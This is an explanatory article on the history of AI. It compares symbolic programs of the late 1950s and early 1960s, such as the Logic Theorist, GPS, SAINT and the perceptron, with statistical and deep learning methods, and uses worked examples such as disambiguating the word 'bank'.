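# Symbolic AI of the Late 1950s and Early 1960s Compared with Statistical and Deep Learning Approaches

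## What separates symbolic AI from statistical and deep learning approaches?

In symbolic AI, people write the symbols, rules and search procedures that a program follows. The best-known AI programs of the late 1950s and early 1960s worked this way, and the approach dominated the field until the late 1980s. Most of today's systems get their knowledge from data instead. Some count how often things occur together and choose the most probable answer. Others, including nearly all the famous ones, are neural networks, which consist of simple connected units whose connection strengths are set by training on examples. Critics in the 1960s argued that machines would not translate or see as well as people do, but the programs they knew were very different from the ones later used for those tasks.

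The approaches are easiest to tell apart by who supplies the knowledge. In symbolic AI, a programmer writes it as explicit rules, often with an expert's help. In a statistical approach, people still decide what to measure, but the program estimates its numerical parameters from examples (its training data) and ranks the possible answers by probability. The measurable properties it uses, such as an edge in a picture or a word in a sentence, are called features, and for a long time people picked most of them by hand.

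Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, automates that step too. *What is deep learning?*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, uses handwritten digits as an example. A person can write code that counts the closed loops in a digit, which helps to separate a 6 from an 8, but has to add more code whenever new handwriting breaks it. A deep network learns the useful properties during training from the pixels and the right answers.

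### One word, three programs

The English word "bank" can mean the side of a river or a place that keeps money. A translator into French has to know which meaning is intended, because French has a different word for each. Linguists call this task word sense disambiguation, and it is small enough to work through with symbolic, statistical and deep learning approaches.

A symbolic program might need only two rules to decide what "bank" means. It chooses the river bank if the sentence contains "river", "water" or "fishing", and the money bank otherwise. These rules work for "We sat on the bank by the water", but they fail for "The bank closed early because of the water", which is about a flooded branch. The programmer can fix this by adding a rule, applied first, that chooses the money bank if "closed" comes straight after "bank". But the new rule gives the wrong meaning for "The bank closed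 to fishing in March", which the first two rules got right, so the programmer has to write another rule.

Such a program needs no training data and very little compute (the amount of calculation a system uses), and anyone can see why it gave its answer. But it needs experts' time, and it typically fails on sentences that nobody anticipated. The method works well within limits. In their survey *Word Sense Disambiguation*, Ide and Véronis (1998) describe a 1975 project in which Kelly and Stone wrote rules by hand for 1,800 ambiguous words and got 92% of cases right where the meanings were far apart. Programs that aimed at full language understanding needed far more hand-made knowledge, and the survey calls them "toy" implementations that handled a tiny fraction of the language. Rules also interact, which makes a large program hard to follow. Terry Winograd, who wrote SHRDLU, a famous program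 that held conversations in English, admitted in a remark reproduced in Stanford CS221's *AI history* that even its author could barely keep the whole program in mind.

For the statistical version, suppose someone has collected 100 sentences containing "bank" and marked the word's meaning in each. The invented counts below show how many sentences contain each of two other words.

| | Money bank (80 sentences) | River bank (20 sentences) |
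| --- | --- | --- |
| Contain "water" | 2 | 10 |
| Contain "closed" | 16 | 1 |

The program gives each meaning a score: the share of all sentences that have this meaning, multiplied, for each clue word, by the share of this meaning's sentences that contain the word. In symbols,

score(meaning) = P(meaning) × P(word 1 | meaning) × P(word 2 | meaning) × …

In "We sat on the bank by the water", the only clue in the table is "water". The money bank scores 80/100 × 2/80 = 0.02 and the river bank 20/100 × 10/20 = 0.10. Dividing each score by their sum turns them into probabilities, and the river bank gets 0.10/0.12, or 83%. The sentence about the flooded branch has two clues. The money bank now scores 0.02 × 16/80 = 0.004 and the river bank 0.10 × 1/20 = 0.005, so the program picks the river bank with a probability of 56% and is wrong again, though only narrowly. The formula treats the clue words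 as independent of each other and ignores grammar, so it can't use the fact that the bank is what closed.

The counts show how useful "closed" is as a clue, so nobody had to think of it. But somebody had to mark 100 sentences by hand, and another 100 for every other ambiguous word. Ide and Véronis call this hand-marking extremely costly. They also show that the data can be thin: in the Brown Corpus, one million words of English, "ash" occurs eight times and only once as the tree. A word that never appears beside a given meaning gets a count of zero, which makes the whole product zero unless the program adjusts for it. The choice of text matters as well. In the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, a favourite source at the time, researchers found hardly any uses of "bank" that were not financial. The statistical programs in the survey mostly reached about 90 to 92% accuracy on small sets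 of words, no better than Kelly and Stone's rules. The tests differ too much for a close comparison, but on these numbers, statistics at first did more to reduce rule-writing than to improve accuracy.

A neural network starts by turning each word into a vector, which is a list of numbers. *Transformer* (Uszkoreit, 2017) explains how the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, then updates these vectors. To update "bank", the network compares it with every other word in the sentence and gives each an attention score. It uses these scores as weights to average all the words' vectors, and a further layer turns that average into a new vector for "bank".

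Suppose, for the flooded branch example, that each vector has just two numbers, the first high for words that often appear near mentions of money and the second high for words that often appear near mentions of rivers. Let "bank" start at (0.5, 0.5), "closed" at (0.9, 0.1), "water" at (0.1, 0.9) and the remaining words at (0, 0). If "bank" and "closed" get weights of 0.4 each, "water" gets 0.1 and the rest share 0.1, the weighted average is (0.57, 0.33). This is closer to the money sense of "bank" because "closed", the verb whose subject is "bank", gets more weight than "water" at the far end of the sentence.

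These weights are made up to give the right answer. A real network has to learn its weights through training, along with much longer vectors whose individual numbers have no such clear meaning. Training begins with random values. After each example, the program measures how far the output was from the right answer and adjusts every parameter (an adjustable number in the model) slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It works out those adjustments using a method called backpropagation.

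This is practical because people don't have to mark the meaning of every word in the training text. *Open Sourcing BERT* (Devlin and Chang, 2018) describes how BERT, a network from Google, learned from Wikipedia by predicting words that the program had hidden, so the hidden words served as the correct answers. Earlier systems gave a word the same vector in every sentence, whereas BERT's vector for a word changes with the context. A slide in Devlin's *Contextual Word Representations with BERT and Other Pre-trained Language Models* gives sample vectors for "bank" that begin (0.9, −0.2, 1.6) in "open a bank account" and (−1.9, −0.4, 0.1) in "on the river bank".

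*Analysis and Evaluation of Language Models for Word Sense Disambiguation* (2020) tested how well programs could tell the two meanings of "bank" apart in sentences from Wikipedia. The training set had 1,061 sentences about money and 46 about rivers. On separate test sentences, always answering "money" was right 95.2% of the time, while programs that compared BERT's vectors with those of the training examples were right 99.6 to 99.8% of the time. People got 98% on a sample of 50 sentences. These scores look closer than they should because most of the sentences are about money. On a measure that gives both meanings equal weight, always answering "money" scores 48.8, a simple classifier trained from scratch 68.2, and the larger BERT model 97.7. The simple classifier had therefore mostly learned to answer "money", while BERT could tell the two meanings apart.

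Finer distinctions are harder. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) used 4,861 test items with meanings from WordNet, a large dictionary database that lists 17 senses for the noun "field" alone. Always choosing the most common sense gives about 62% accuracy. Smaller networks trained on hand-labelled senses reach about 80 to 85%, and the best large language models reach about 95% when given the list of senses. Professional lexicographers often disagree on the hardest items, so some of the remaining answers marked wrong are probably not errors in any useful sense.

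Deep learning needs a lot of data and compute to do this. Devlin and Chang credit Google's special-purpose chips with letting them experiment fast enough to make BERT work, and Philippov and colleagues name cost as the main constraint now. The *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) cites an overview by Navigli from the same year that finds persistent failures on rare meanings. When a network does fail, the reason can be hard to find. In *Does BERT Make Any Sense?* (2019), a program using BERT's vectors confused a "grass bank" with a "river bank". The training sentence it matched shared a military setting with the test sentence, which may explain the error, but there is no rule to look up and correct.

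### From Dartmouth to large language models

The field got its name from *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, in which McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) sought funding for ten people to spend two months on the conjecture that researchers could in principle describe learning and every other feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to imitate it. Their list of topics covered both approaches, with "rules of reasoning" and "neuron nets" under separate headings. They thought the main obstacle was a lack of good programs, not of machine capacity. For neural networks, at least, they were badly wrong. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* attributes the eventual success of neural networks largely to faster chips and the mass of data on the web.

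- 1956: The Dartmouth workshop meets for about eight weeks. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who attend, have already written the Logic Theorist, a program that proves theorems.
- 1960s to 1980s: Hand-written rules dominate. They reach their commercial peak in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules supplied by specialists such as doctors. The market for these collapses late in the decade.
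- Late 1980s and 1990s: Probability moves in. IBM extends its statistical methods from speech recognition to translation, and Judea Pearl's 1988 book gives AI researchers a way to reason with uncertain beliefs. By about 1992, according to Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms*, statistical parsing of sentences has displaced hand-written rules in mainstream research. Neural networks revive after 1986 but stay marginal.
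- 2012: AlexNet, a deep neural network, wins the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and deep learning spreads quickly from there.
- From about 2020: Large language models take over much of the work on language. GPT-3, from 2020, learned by predicting the next word in a text, and its successors run today's chatbots.

### Where the labels overlap

These dates mark when each approach was dominant, but all of them began earlier. Arthur Samuel's checkers program was adjusting its own numerical weights in the 1950s, and in 1958 Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early neural network that learned to recognise simple images. Researchers also applied statistics to language early. Ide and Véronis cite Madhu and Lytle, who in 1965 chose word senses with a formula much like the one above and got about 90% right. Most such ideas went untested for decades because so little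 text was machine-readable.

The label "AI" can also mislead, because around 1990 much of the work that came to replace rule-based methods went by other names. According to Communications of the ACM, IBM did not regard its speech recognition group as doing AI, even though the American defence agency ARPA had classed its own speech programme as AI. In the 1990s and 2000s many researchers preferred the term "machine learning", partly to distance themselves from the failures of symbolic AI, according to the Stanford CS221 notes.

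Many systems combine symbolic and statistical methods. In 1973 Weiss had a program learn its disambiguation rules from marked sentences, so the rules were symbolic but derived statistically. Pearl's networks attach probabilities to relationships that human experts define. Even the 2026 test of language models depends on a list of word senses that lexicographers drew up by hand.

Statistical approaches and deep learning are the hardest pair to separate, because a neural network is itself a statistical model. Training estimates its parameters from data, and its output is usually a set of probabilities. The writer Ted Chiang has suggested that "applied statistics" would have been a better name for AI from the start. According to Communications of the ACM, that name fits most current systems but not those of the 1960s to the 1980s, when the leading methods were not based on probability. In common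 usage, "statistical" refers mainly to the systems of the 1990s and 2000s, for which people still chose the features, and "deep learning" refers to networks that learn their own features.

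## How did the symbolic programs of 1956 to 1963 work, and where did they stop?

The best-known symbolic programs of 1956 to 1963 solved problems by searching. A person described the problem in symbols and listed the steps the program could take, and the program tried sequences of steps until one reached the answer. The number of possible sequences is usually enormous, so the programmers added heuristics, which are rules of thumb for which options to try first or skip. These programs proved theorems, solved puzzles and did university calculus problems, but their methods did not work on much larger problems.

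### The Logic Theorist and Wang's prover

Newell and Simon built the Logic Theorist with Cliff Shaw, a programmer at the RAND Corporation. They had hoped to start with chess, then tried geometry, and turned to logic partly because Simon owned a copy of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. *In Pursuit of Mind* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992) dates the program's first proof on a computer to 9 August 1956.

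The theorem was number 2.01 in *Principia*, (p → ¬p) → ¬p. The arrow means "implies" and ¬ means "not", so the theorem is that a statement which implies its own falsehood is false. The Logic Theorist worked backward from the theorem, looking for an axiom that could produce it. One axiom is (p ∨ p) → p, where ∨ means "or". Replacing p with ¬p gives (¬p ∨ ¬p) → ¬p. *Principia* defines A → B as ¬A ∨ B, so ¬p ∨ ¬p can be rewritten as p → ¬p, which turns the axiom into the theorem.

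When no substitution proves a statement B, the program looks for a known theorem of the form A → B and then tries to prove A. For example, theorem 2.45 is ¬(p ∨ q) → ¬p, and an earlier theorem has the form (X → Y) → (¬Y → ¬X). Substituting p for X and p ∨ q for Y makes the right-hand side theorem 2.45, which leaves p → (p ∨ q) to prove. That is also an earlier theorem, so the proof is complete. Searching forward from the axioms would be far slower, because they lead to an unlimited number of theorems, nearly all of them irrelevant.

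The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in *Principia*. In most of the 14 failures, it ran out of time or memory. It took 12 minutes to prove theorem 2.45 and gave up on theorem 2.31 after 23 minutes. *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (Wang, 1960) quotes these results and compares them with those of a program Hao Wang wrote at IBM in the summer of 1958. Wang's program proved all 52 theorems in under five minutes, and spent most of that time reading the input and printing the proofs.

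Wang used no heuristics. His program puts what a theorem assumes on the left and what it concludes on the right, and then takes the formulas apart, one logical symbol at a time. A formula that begins with "not" moves to the other side and loses its "not". An "or" on the right splits into its two halves. For theorem 2.45 the steps are:

| Left | Right |
| --- | --- |
| ¬(p ∨ q) | ¬p |
| (nothing) | ¬p, p ∨ q |
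| p | p ∨ q |
| p | p, q |

The last line has p on both sides. If everything on the left is true, something on the right must be true, so the theorem holds. Every step removes a symbol, so the procedure always finishes. If it finishes with no letter appearing on both sides, making the left-hand letters true and the right-hand letters false gives a counterexample. The work can still grow quickly, because an "or" on the left splits the problem into two parts that both need checking, but the theorems in *Principia* are too short for this to matter.

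Wang's program took under a quarter of a second of computing time on theorem 2.45, while the Logic Theorist took 12 minutes. Part of the gap may come from the computers, since Wang used an IBM 704 and the Logic Theorist ran on RAND's JOHNNIAC. Newell, Shaw and Simon had rejected automatic procedures, arguing that one of them would need thousands of years to prove this theorem. Wang replied that they had picked a particularly inefficient procedure for the comparison.

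Simon and Newell defended the Logic Theorist as an attempt to explain human thinking. In *Human Problem Solving*, their 1970 account of the theory, they point out that a brute-force search for proofs would have to examine a number of possibilities hundreds or thousands of digits long, whereas the Logic Theorist typically searched about 50 branches for its harder proofs. They also concede that the early evidence that it worked the way people do was slim. The program may still have been worth building as psychology, but Wang's result is a better guide to what machines could prove. His advantage came from better mathematics, which he took from logicians such as Herbrand and Gentzen.

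Wang also tried the next part of *Principia*, which adds the words "all" and "some". No procedure can settle every statement in this larger logic. His program proved about 85% of the book's roughly 150 theorems of this kind in about an hour. He was surprised to find that all the theorems fell within a simple class that a procedure can settle, so these standard test problems were much easier than the logic as a whole.

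### The General Problem Solver

The Logic Theorist could only do logic. In 1957 Newell, Shaw and Simon began the General Problem Solver (GPS), which separated the method of search from the facts about any one kind of problem. Its method was means-ends analysis: find a difference between what you have and what you want, and look for a step that reduces it. Newell (1963), in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*, describes three kinds of goal that call on one another:

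1. **Transform.** Compare the present situation with the desired one. If they match, stop. If not, pick the most important difference.
2. **Reduce.** Look in a table for an operator (one of the permitted steps) that affects this kind of difference.
3. **Apply.** Check whether the operator fits the present situation. If it does, apply it and go back to the first step. If it doesn't, set a new goal of reaching a situation that it does fit.

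On some problems, each step removes a difference without bringing back an earlier one. In one of Newell's examples, GPS has to turn "R and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". The two halves are in the wrong order, so GPS swaps them. The bracket has "implies" where it should have "or", so GPS rewrites it as "P or Q", then swaps the letters to get "Q or P".

The missionaries-and-cannibals puzzle is harder to solve this way. Three missionaries and three cannibals want to cross a river from the left bank. Their boat carries one or two people, and cannibals must never outnumber missionaries on a bank where there are any missionaries. A natural measure of the difference from the goal is the number of people still on the left bank. The table gives one of the shortest solutions, with M for a missionary and C for a cannibal.

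| Crossing | In the boat | Left bank afterwards | People still on the left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | | MMMCCC | 6 |
| 1, to the right | CC | MMMC | 4 |
| 2, to the left | C | MMMCC | 5 |
| 3, to the right | CC | MMM | 3 |
| 4, to the left | C | MMMC | 4 |
| 5, to the right | MM | MC | 2 |
| 6, to the left | MC | MMCC | 4 |
| 7, to the right | MM | CC | 2 |
| 8, to the left | C | CCC | 3 |
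| 9, to the right | CC | C | 1 |
| 10, to the left | C | CC | 2 |
| 11, to the right | CC | (nobody) | 0 |

At the start, six people are on the wrong bank, and the operator that reduces this number most is to send two across. Two missionaries can't go, because the one left behind would face three cannibals, so two cannibals go. Four people remain on the left, and the same operator would help again, but the boat is on the other side. Means-ends analysis handles this well by making the boat's return a new goal. Sending one person back with it undoes the least progress.

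A program that always chose the smallest remaining difference would get stuck at crossing 6. Only two people are left to move, and the obvious choice is again to send back one person. But sending back a missionary leaves the other missionary on the right outnumbered, and sending back a cannibal leaves the missionary on the left outnumbered. Sending back two cannibals would leave the missionary on the left with three cannibals, and sending back two missionaries would just undo crossing 5. The only way forward is to send back one of each, which raises the number of people on the left bank from two to four.

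GPS solved the missionaries and cannibals puzzle. It kept a record of its goals and could go back and try another operator when one failed. At the hardest point, this was ordinary trial and error, which worked because the puzzle is small. With zero to three missionaries on the left, zero to three cannibals there, and the boat on either side, there are only 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 arrangements, many of which break the rules, so a program that didn't use goals at all could check every one.

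*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 attack on the field, quotes a 1962 paper in which Newell acknowledged that most of the problems of organising such programs were still unsolved to some extent. In a 1976 passage that Calvin University reproduces in a lab exercise, the AI researcher Drew McDermott called GPS "a particularly stupid program to solve puzzles" and said "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher" would have been a better name. His description was unkind but fairly accurate, since GPS evaluated each step by features of the current situation and not by the route as a whole.

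### Geometry, calculus and common sense

Herbert Gelernter's geometry machine, built at IBM and running by 1959, also worked backward from the theorem. To prove two angles equal, it might look for two triangles that contained them and try to prove the triangles congruent. A figure with a dozen lines contains many pairs of triangles, most of which don't help with the proof. Gelernter therefore gave the program a diagram, as coordinates for the points, so that it could measure the triangles. If two triangles plainly differed in the diagram, the program immediately dropped the subgoal of proving them congruent.

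The University of Texas's *Counterexamples* explains why this is safe. A subgoal that is false in the diagram can't be part of any general theorem, while one that is true there still needs a proof because it may be true by coincidence. Unlike most heuristics, this one never throws away the right answer, but it depends on having a quick way to draw an example of the problem, which few other subjects offer.

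The machine's most famous proof showed that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal by comparing the triangle with its own mirror image, without drawing extra lines. Dreyfus notes that this proof goes back to Pappus, around the year 300, though one reviewer thought the greatest mathematicians of 2,000 years had missed it. By 1963, machines were not proving interesting theorems in number theory, as Gelernter had predicted they would be.

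James Slagle's program SAINT did symbolic integration, which means finding a formula whose derivative is known. Given ∫ x·e^(x²) dx, a calculus student substitutes u = x², which gives ½ ∫ e^u du. This is a standard form that integrates to ½ e^u, so the answer is ½ e^(x²). SAINT worked the same way. It first checked its list of standard forms, and if none fitted, it tried substitutions and other rewritings, each of which gave new integrals to solve. In *A Heuristic Program that Solves Symbolic Integration Problems in Freshman Calculus*, Slagle reports that SAINT solved 52 of 54 problems from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, at an average of two minutes each on an IBM 7090, and compares its level to that of a good first-year student.

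SAINT succeeded on problems that people find hard. *Symbolic Integration* (Moses, 1967) describes a later program, SIN, which had several more methods of integration and solved most of SAINT's problems in under a second. Some of that speed may have come from faster hardware, as with Wang's improvement on the Logic Theorist, but in both integration and logic, knowing more mathematics greatly reduced the need for search.

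John McCarthy's Advice Taker of 1958 was a proposal, not a working program. He wanted people to be able to improve the program by telling it things, without rewriting its code. All its knowledge would be sentences in logic, and it would decide what to do by deducing consequences from them. In his example, someone sitting at a desk at home wants to get to the airport. The program has statements that the desk and the car are at home, that home and the airport are in the same county, that people can walk around at home, and that they can drive within a county. From these and some general rules about movement, it should deduce a plan to walk to the car and then drive to the airport. The example needs about a dozen statements, but everyday life needs vastly more, and each extra statement adds to the deductions a program can make, most of them useless for the task.

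### The combinatorial explosion

Chess shows why search becomes unmanageable. A player typically has about 35 legal moves, and each allows about 35 replies, so there are about 35 × 35 = 1,225 ways for each side to move once. Looking *d* half-moves ahead (a half-move is one move by one player) gives about 35^*d* lines of play, an exponential growth known as the combinatorial explosion.

| Half-moves ahead | All 35 moves | Only 7 moves each time |
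| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1,225 | 49 |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 2,401 |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 117,649 |
| 10 | 2.8 × 10^15 | 282 million |

A computer that examined a million lines a second would need about 87 years to look ten half-moves ahead. A computer a thousand times faster would need 32 days, but looking two half-moves further would take it 107 years.

The right-hand column shows how a heuristic reduces the search. Alex Bernstein's 1957 chess program, which ran on the IBM 704, considered only seven plausible moves in each position and looked four half-moves ahead. This cut the number of lines from 1.5 million to 2,401, at the risk of leaving out the best move. The number of lines still multiplies by seven with every half-move, so the heuristic slows the growth but leaves it exponential.

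Alpha-beta pruning, which Newell, Shaw and Simon's own chess program already had, carries no such risk. Once a program has found one reply that makes a move worse than an alternative it has already examined, it can ignore all the other replies to that move and still choose the same move as a full search would. If it happens to examine the best moves first, searching ten half-moves ahead takes about 2 × 35^5, or 105 million, lines. This roughly doubles how far ahead the program can look in the same time, though the number of lines still grows exponentially with depth.

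None of this was enough for good chess in 1960. According to Dreyfus, the Newell, Shaw and Simon program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves that October, three years after Simon had predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years. Arthur Samuel's program did better at checkers, which offers fewer choices at each turn, and beat a former Connecticut champion.

The arithmetic also explains why early results looked promising. Suppose a heuristic leaves three options at each step. A problem that takes four steps then has 81 sequences, and a slow computer can try them all. A problem that takes 20 steps has 3.5 billion. On the four-step problem, this heuristic and an excellent one that leaves a single option both succeed within minutes, so researchers can't distinguish them by testing only small problems.

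In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published a survey of AI by James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge. His central criticism was that researchers had failed to account for the combinatorial explosion, and that this was a general cause of the field's disappointments. He thought the successful programs relied on detailed human knowledge of one narrow subject, while general-purpose programs failed as problems grew. Even chess programs, which used a lot of expert knowledge, had only reached the level of a decent club amateur. Government support for AI research in Britain shrank afterwards.

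McCarthy replied in a review the following year, arguing that Lighthill had divided AI into automation and the study of the brain, with robots as a weak bridge between them, and had left out its actual subject, problem solving, whether by people or machines. Researchers also already knew about the combinatorial explosion. According to Laird and Rosenbloom, Newell based his 1955 chess design on rules of thumb because the full set of possibilities was unmanageable. But researchers had not overcome the problem, and Lighthill was largely right about the general-purpose programs. McCarthy's review itself complained that too many researchers got a computer to do something new and wrote a paper to announce it, without working out which mechanism was responsible. Lighthill's pessimism about chess proved less accurate, since faster computers and better search enabled the program Deep Blue to beat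 the world champion in 1997.

### What people had to supply

Lighthill's remark about human knowledge applies even to GPS, the most general of these programs. Newell reports that the general part took up 4,700 words of computer memory, the part for logic another 2,100, and the part for missionaries and cannibals 900. For each new kind of problem, a person had to write the list of operators, a routine to compare two situations, a ranking of the differences by importance, and the table that matched differences to operators, along with more than a dozen smaller items. The missionaries puzzle also needed its own routine for the boat crossings, because GPS's notation for the rules of logic didn't suit them. This version of GPS had only those two kinds of problem in finished form.

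A person therefore does much of the thinking before the program starts, by reading the puzzle and deciding that only the number of people on each bank and the position of the boat matter. The usual wording doesn't rule out a bridge upstream or a leak in the boat, but human readers know to ignore these possibilities. The input to GPS was a few numbers and a list of crossings, so the program didn't have to rule them out.

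The choice of description can also determine how hard the search is. In a 1968 paper, Amarel worked through a series of formulations of the missionaries and cannibals puzzle to show how much easier a good one makes it, but he found those formulations himself. McCarthy wanted the machine to do this work. *Representation of the Missionaries and Cannibals Problem* (1972), a note from his files, shows that fourteen years after the Advice Taker he was still looking for a formulation that would accept a statement of the puzzle containing just the information available to a person who hears it.

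## What could the learning machines of the same years do, and why were they set aside?

The learning machines of 1957 to 1963 could tell simple shapes apart, recognise some hand-printed letters, and play checkers better than the man who programmed them. They depended on features that people chose or that were wired at random, because nobody had a reliable way to train a machine to find good features itself. Most AI researchers had dropped the approach by the early 1970s, before a method for training machines to find their own features became widely known in 1986.

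In 1960 learning was still a serious rival to symbolic AI. *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Minsky, 1961) listed pattern recognition and learning among the field's five main areas, along with search, planning and induction. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, was at first as prominent as Minsky, McCarthy, Newell and Simon, according to *Communications of the ACM*. *An Interview with Oliver Selfridge* recounts that Newell turned to AI after meeting Selfridge, who worked on pattern recognition.

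### The perceptron

In *The Perceptron*, Rosenblatt (1958) proposed a model of how a brain might store what it has seen, and framed it in "probability theory rather than symbolic logic". The basic version has three layers. Sensory units respond to light. Each association unit adds up signals from some of the sensory units, over fixed and largely random connections, and switches on if the total reaches a threshold. A response unit then adds up the signals from the association units, each multiplied by a weight, to produce the machine's answer. Only these weights change during training.

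In today's notation, a response unit with inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, weights w₁, w₂ and so on, and an adjustable constant b (the bias, which does the job of a threshold) works like this:

output = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b > 0, and 0 otherwise.

After each example, the training rule compares the output with the right answer:

new wᵢ = old wᵢ + (right answer − output) × xᵢ

new b = old b + (right answer − output)

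If the output is correct, the rule leaves the weights unchanged. If the unit stayed off when it should have come on, the rule raises the weight of every input that was on. If the unit came on wrongly, the rule lowers those weights.

The logical function OR is a small example. The correct output is 1 if at least one input is 1. All the weights start at zero.

| Step | Inputs | Right answer | Sum | Output | w₁, w₂, b afterwards |
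| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 (wrong) | 0, 1, 1 |
| 3 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 4 | 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 (wrong) | 0, 1, 0 |
| 6 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 7 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 (wrong) | 1, 1, 1 |
| 8 | 1, 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 9 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 (wrong) | 1, 1, 0 |

After four corrections, the unit turns on whenever x₁ + x₂ is above zero. This gives the right answer in all four cases, so the weights stop changing.

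Rosenblatt (1962) proves in *Principles of Neurodynamics* that this kind of training finds weights that give the right answer for every example, provided that such weights exist and every example keeps recurring. It needs only a finite number of corrections, whatever the starting weights or the order of the examples.

A later, shorter proof than Rosenblatt's shows why. Each example is a vector of its inputs followed by a 1 for the bias, and R is the length of the longest such vector. Suppose a set of weights of length 1 gets every example right by a margin of at least γ. Each correction then moves the current weights at least γ further in the direction of that solution, so after k corrections from zero they have moved at least kγ in that direction. Corrections happen only when the current weights get an example wrong, so each one adds at most R² to the square of the weights' length, and after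 k corrections that length is at most R√k. Since kγ can't be more than R√k, k can't be more than (R/γ)². For OR, the weights (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) have a margin of 1/3 and R² is 3, which gives a limit of 27 corrections, while the example needed four. Rosenblatt's own limits were loose too, and he called them poor estimates of the actual number of steps.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that suitable weights exist. Rosenblatt showed that they always do if the machine has one association unit for every possible picture, but a 20-by-20 grid of on-or-off points has about 10^120 possible pictures. If there are more pictures to classify than association units, some ways of classifying them are impossible. As the number of pictures grows, the chance that the machine can learn a random classification approaches zero. Useful classifications aren't random, though, so only experiments could show how much a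 machine of practical size would learn.

### What the Mark I recognised

Rosenblatt's laboratory built such a machine, the Mark I, and *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (Hay, Lynch and Smith, 1960) describes its parts. The machine had 400 light sensors, in a 20 by 20 grid at the back of a camera, wired through a plugboard to 512 association units. Each association unit had one adjustable weight, a potentiometer (a variable resistor like a volume knob) turned by a small electric motor. The weights fed eight response units. In the manual's wiring examples, each association unit serves only one response, so a machine that used all eight would average 64 weights per response.

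Training was slow. The operator put a pattern in front of the camera, pressed a button, and flipped the switch beside each response light that was wrong. Motors then turned the potentiometers of the active association units, at no more than about a sixteenth of a revolution per minute, while the operator checked every few seconds whether the answer had changed. To erase what the machine had learned, the operator had to wait about ten minutes for the motors to fall silent, then wait again at a second setting.

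The results were mixed. In *Perceptron Applications in Photo Interpretation*, Murray (1961) trained the Mark I to respond to the letter X and then tested it on ten letters. It responded to all ten X's, but also to 53 of the 90 other letters, including every E and every O. It responded to only one K in ten, although a K looks much more like an X to a person than an O does. It did better with simpler shapes, finding every X with a false alarm rate of 17%. In a smaller test, combining four looks at each pattern in different positions cut the false alarm rate from 27% to 3%.

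Murray also tried more practical targets. The machine detected a ship in 20 of 24 cluttered images, with three false alarms in 24 images of clutter alone. It detected 11 of 12 aircraft in revetments (protective walls on an airfield), with two false alarms in 36. These good results came from simplified images. The researchers had traced silhouettes from aerial photographs and filled them in, because the Mark I registered only black and white at very low resolution and couldn't use the photographs themselves. The ship also always pointed the same way.

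Rosenblatt acknowledged the perceptron's limits. A basic perceptron that had learned to tell circles from triangles in the lower half of its view would not recognise them in the upper half without more training. It also couldn't break a scene into parts. To add up a million digits, it would need to represent every possible sequence of a million digits, while a machine that kept a running total would need only about 100 million states. Symbolic programs do this kind of task easily. Rosenblatt thought that perceptrons with more layers, or with connections within a layer, would generalise better, but he called scene analysis the least understood problem of all.

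### Checkers and demons

Samuel's checkers program combined learning with the kind of search that symbolic programs used. It looked at least three half-moves ahead and described each position with 38 numerical features, according to the Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (2002). It scored the positions at the end of the search by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results. Then it worked backward to the current position, assuming that it would always choose the move with the highest score and its opponent the move with the lowest.

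The program learned its weights from experience. Suppose a position has a value of 2 for control of the centre and −1 for freedom of movement, with weights of 3 and 1. Its direct score is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. If a search from the same position gives a score of 8, the direct score was too low, so the program should raise the first weight and lower the second. With repeated adjustments, the direct score gradually comes to match the score from a deeper search. Setting every weight to zero would also make the two scores agree, so Samuel gave the count of pieces a large weight that the program couldn't change.

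*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) reports that a checkers program became better than its author after only eight to ten hours of play. One version played against another whose weights stayed fixed during each game, and if the learning version won, the other took over its weights. Good amateurs called the result "tricky but beatable". Samuel also tried having the program memorise about 53,000 positions with their scores from search, so that a later search that reached one of them could build on the earlier search. Memorising helped most in openings and endings, while adjusting the weights helped most in the middle of the game.

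The program's 1962 win over the former Connecticut champion gave it a bigger reputation than it deserved. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* says that people came to think of checkers as solved and that researchers largely ignored it for over 25 years. Samuel's 1967 paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, described a much stronger version that combined features in a new way but still couldn't beat the best players.

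Selfridge's Pandemonium, named after the capital of hell in *Paradise Lost*, was a design for recognising patterns such as letters. He called its parts demons. Some demons each measure one feature of the image, such as a vertical line, a closed loop or a slanting leg. Each letter has its own demon, which computes a weighted sum of those measurements, and a final demon picks the letter with the highest total. The demon for R might give the three features weights of 1, 1 and 2, and the demon for P might give them 2, 2 and −2. An image with all three features scores 4 for R and 2 for P. Without the slanting leg, it scores 2 for R and 4 for P.

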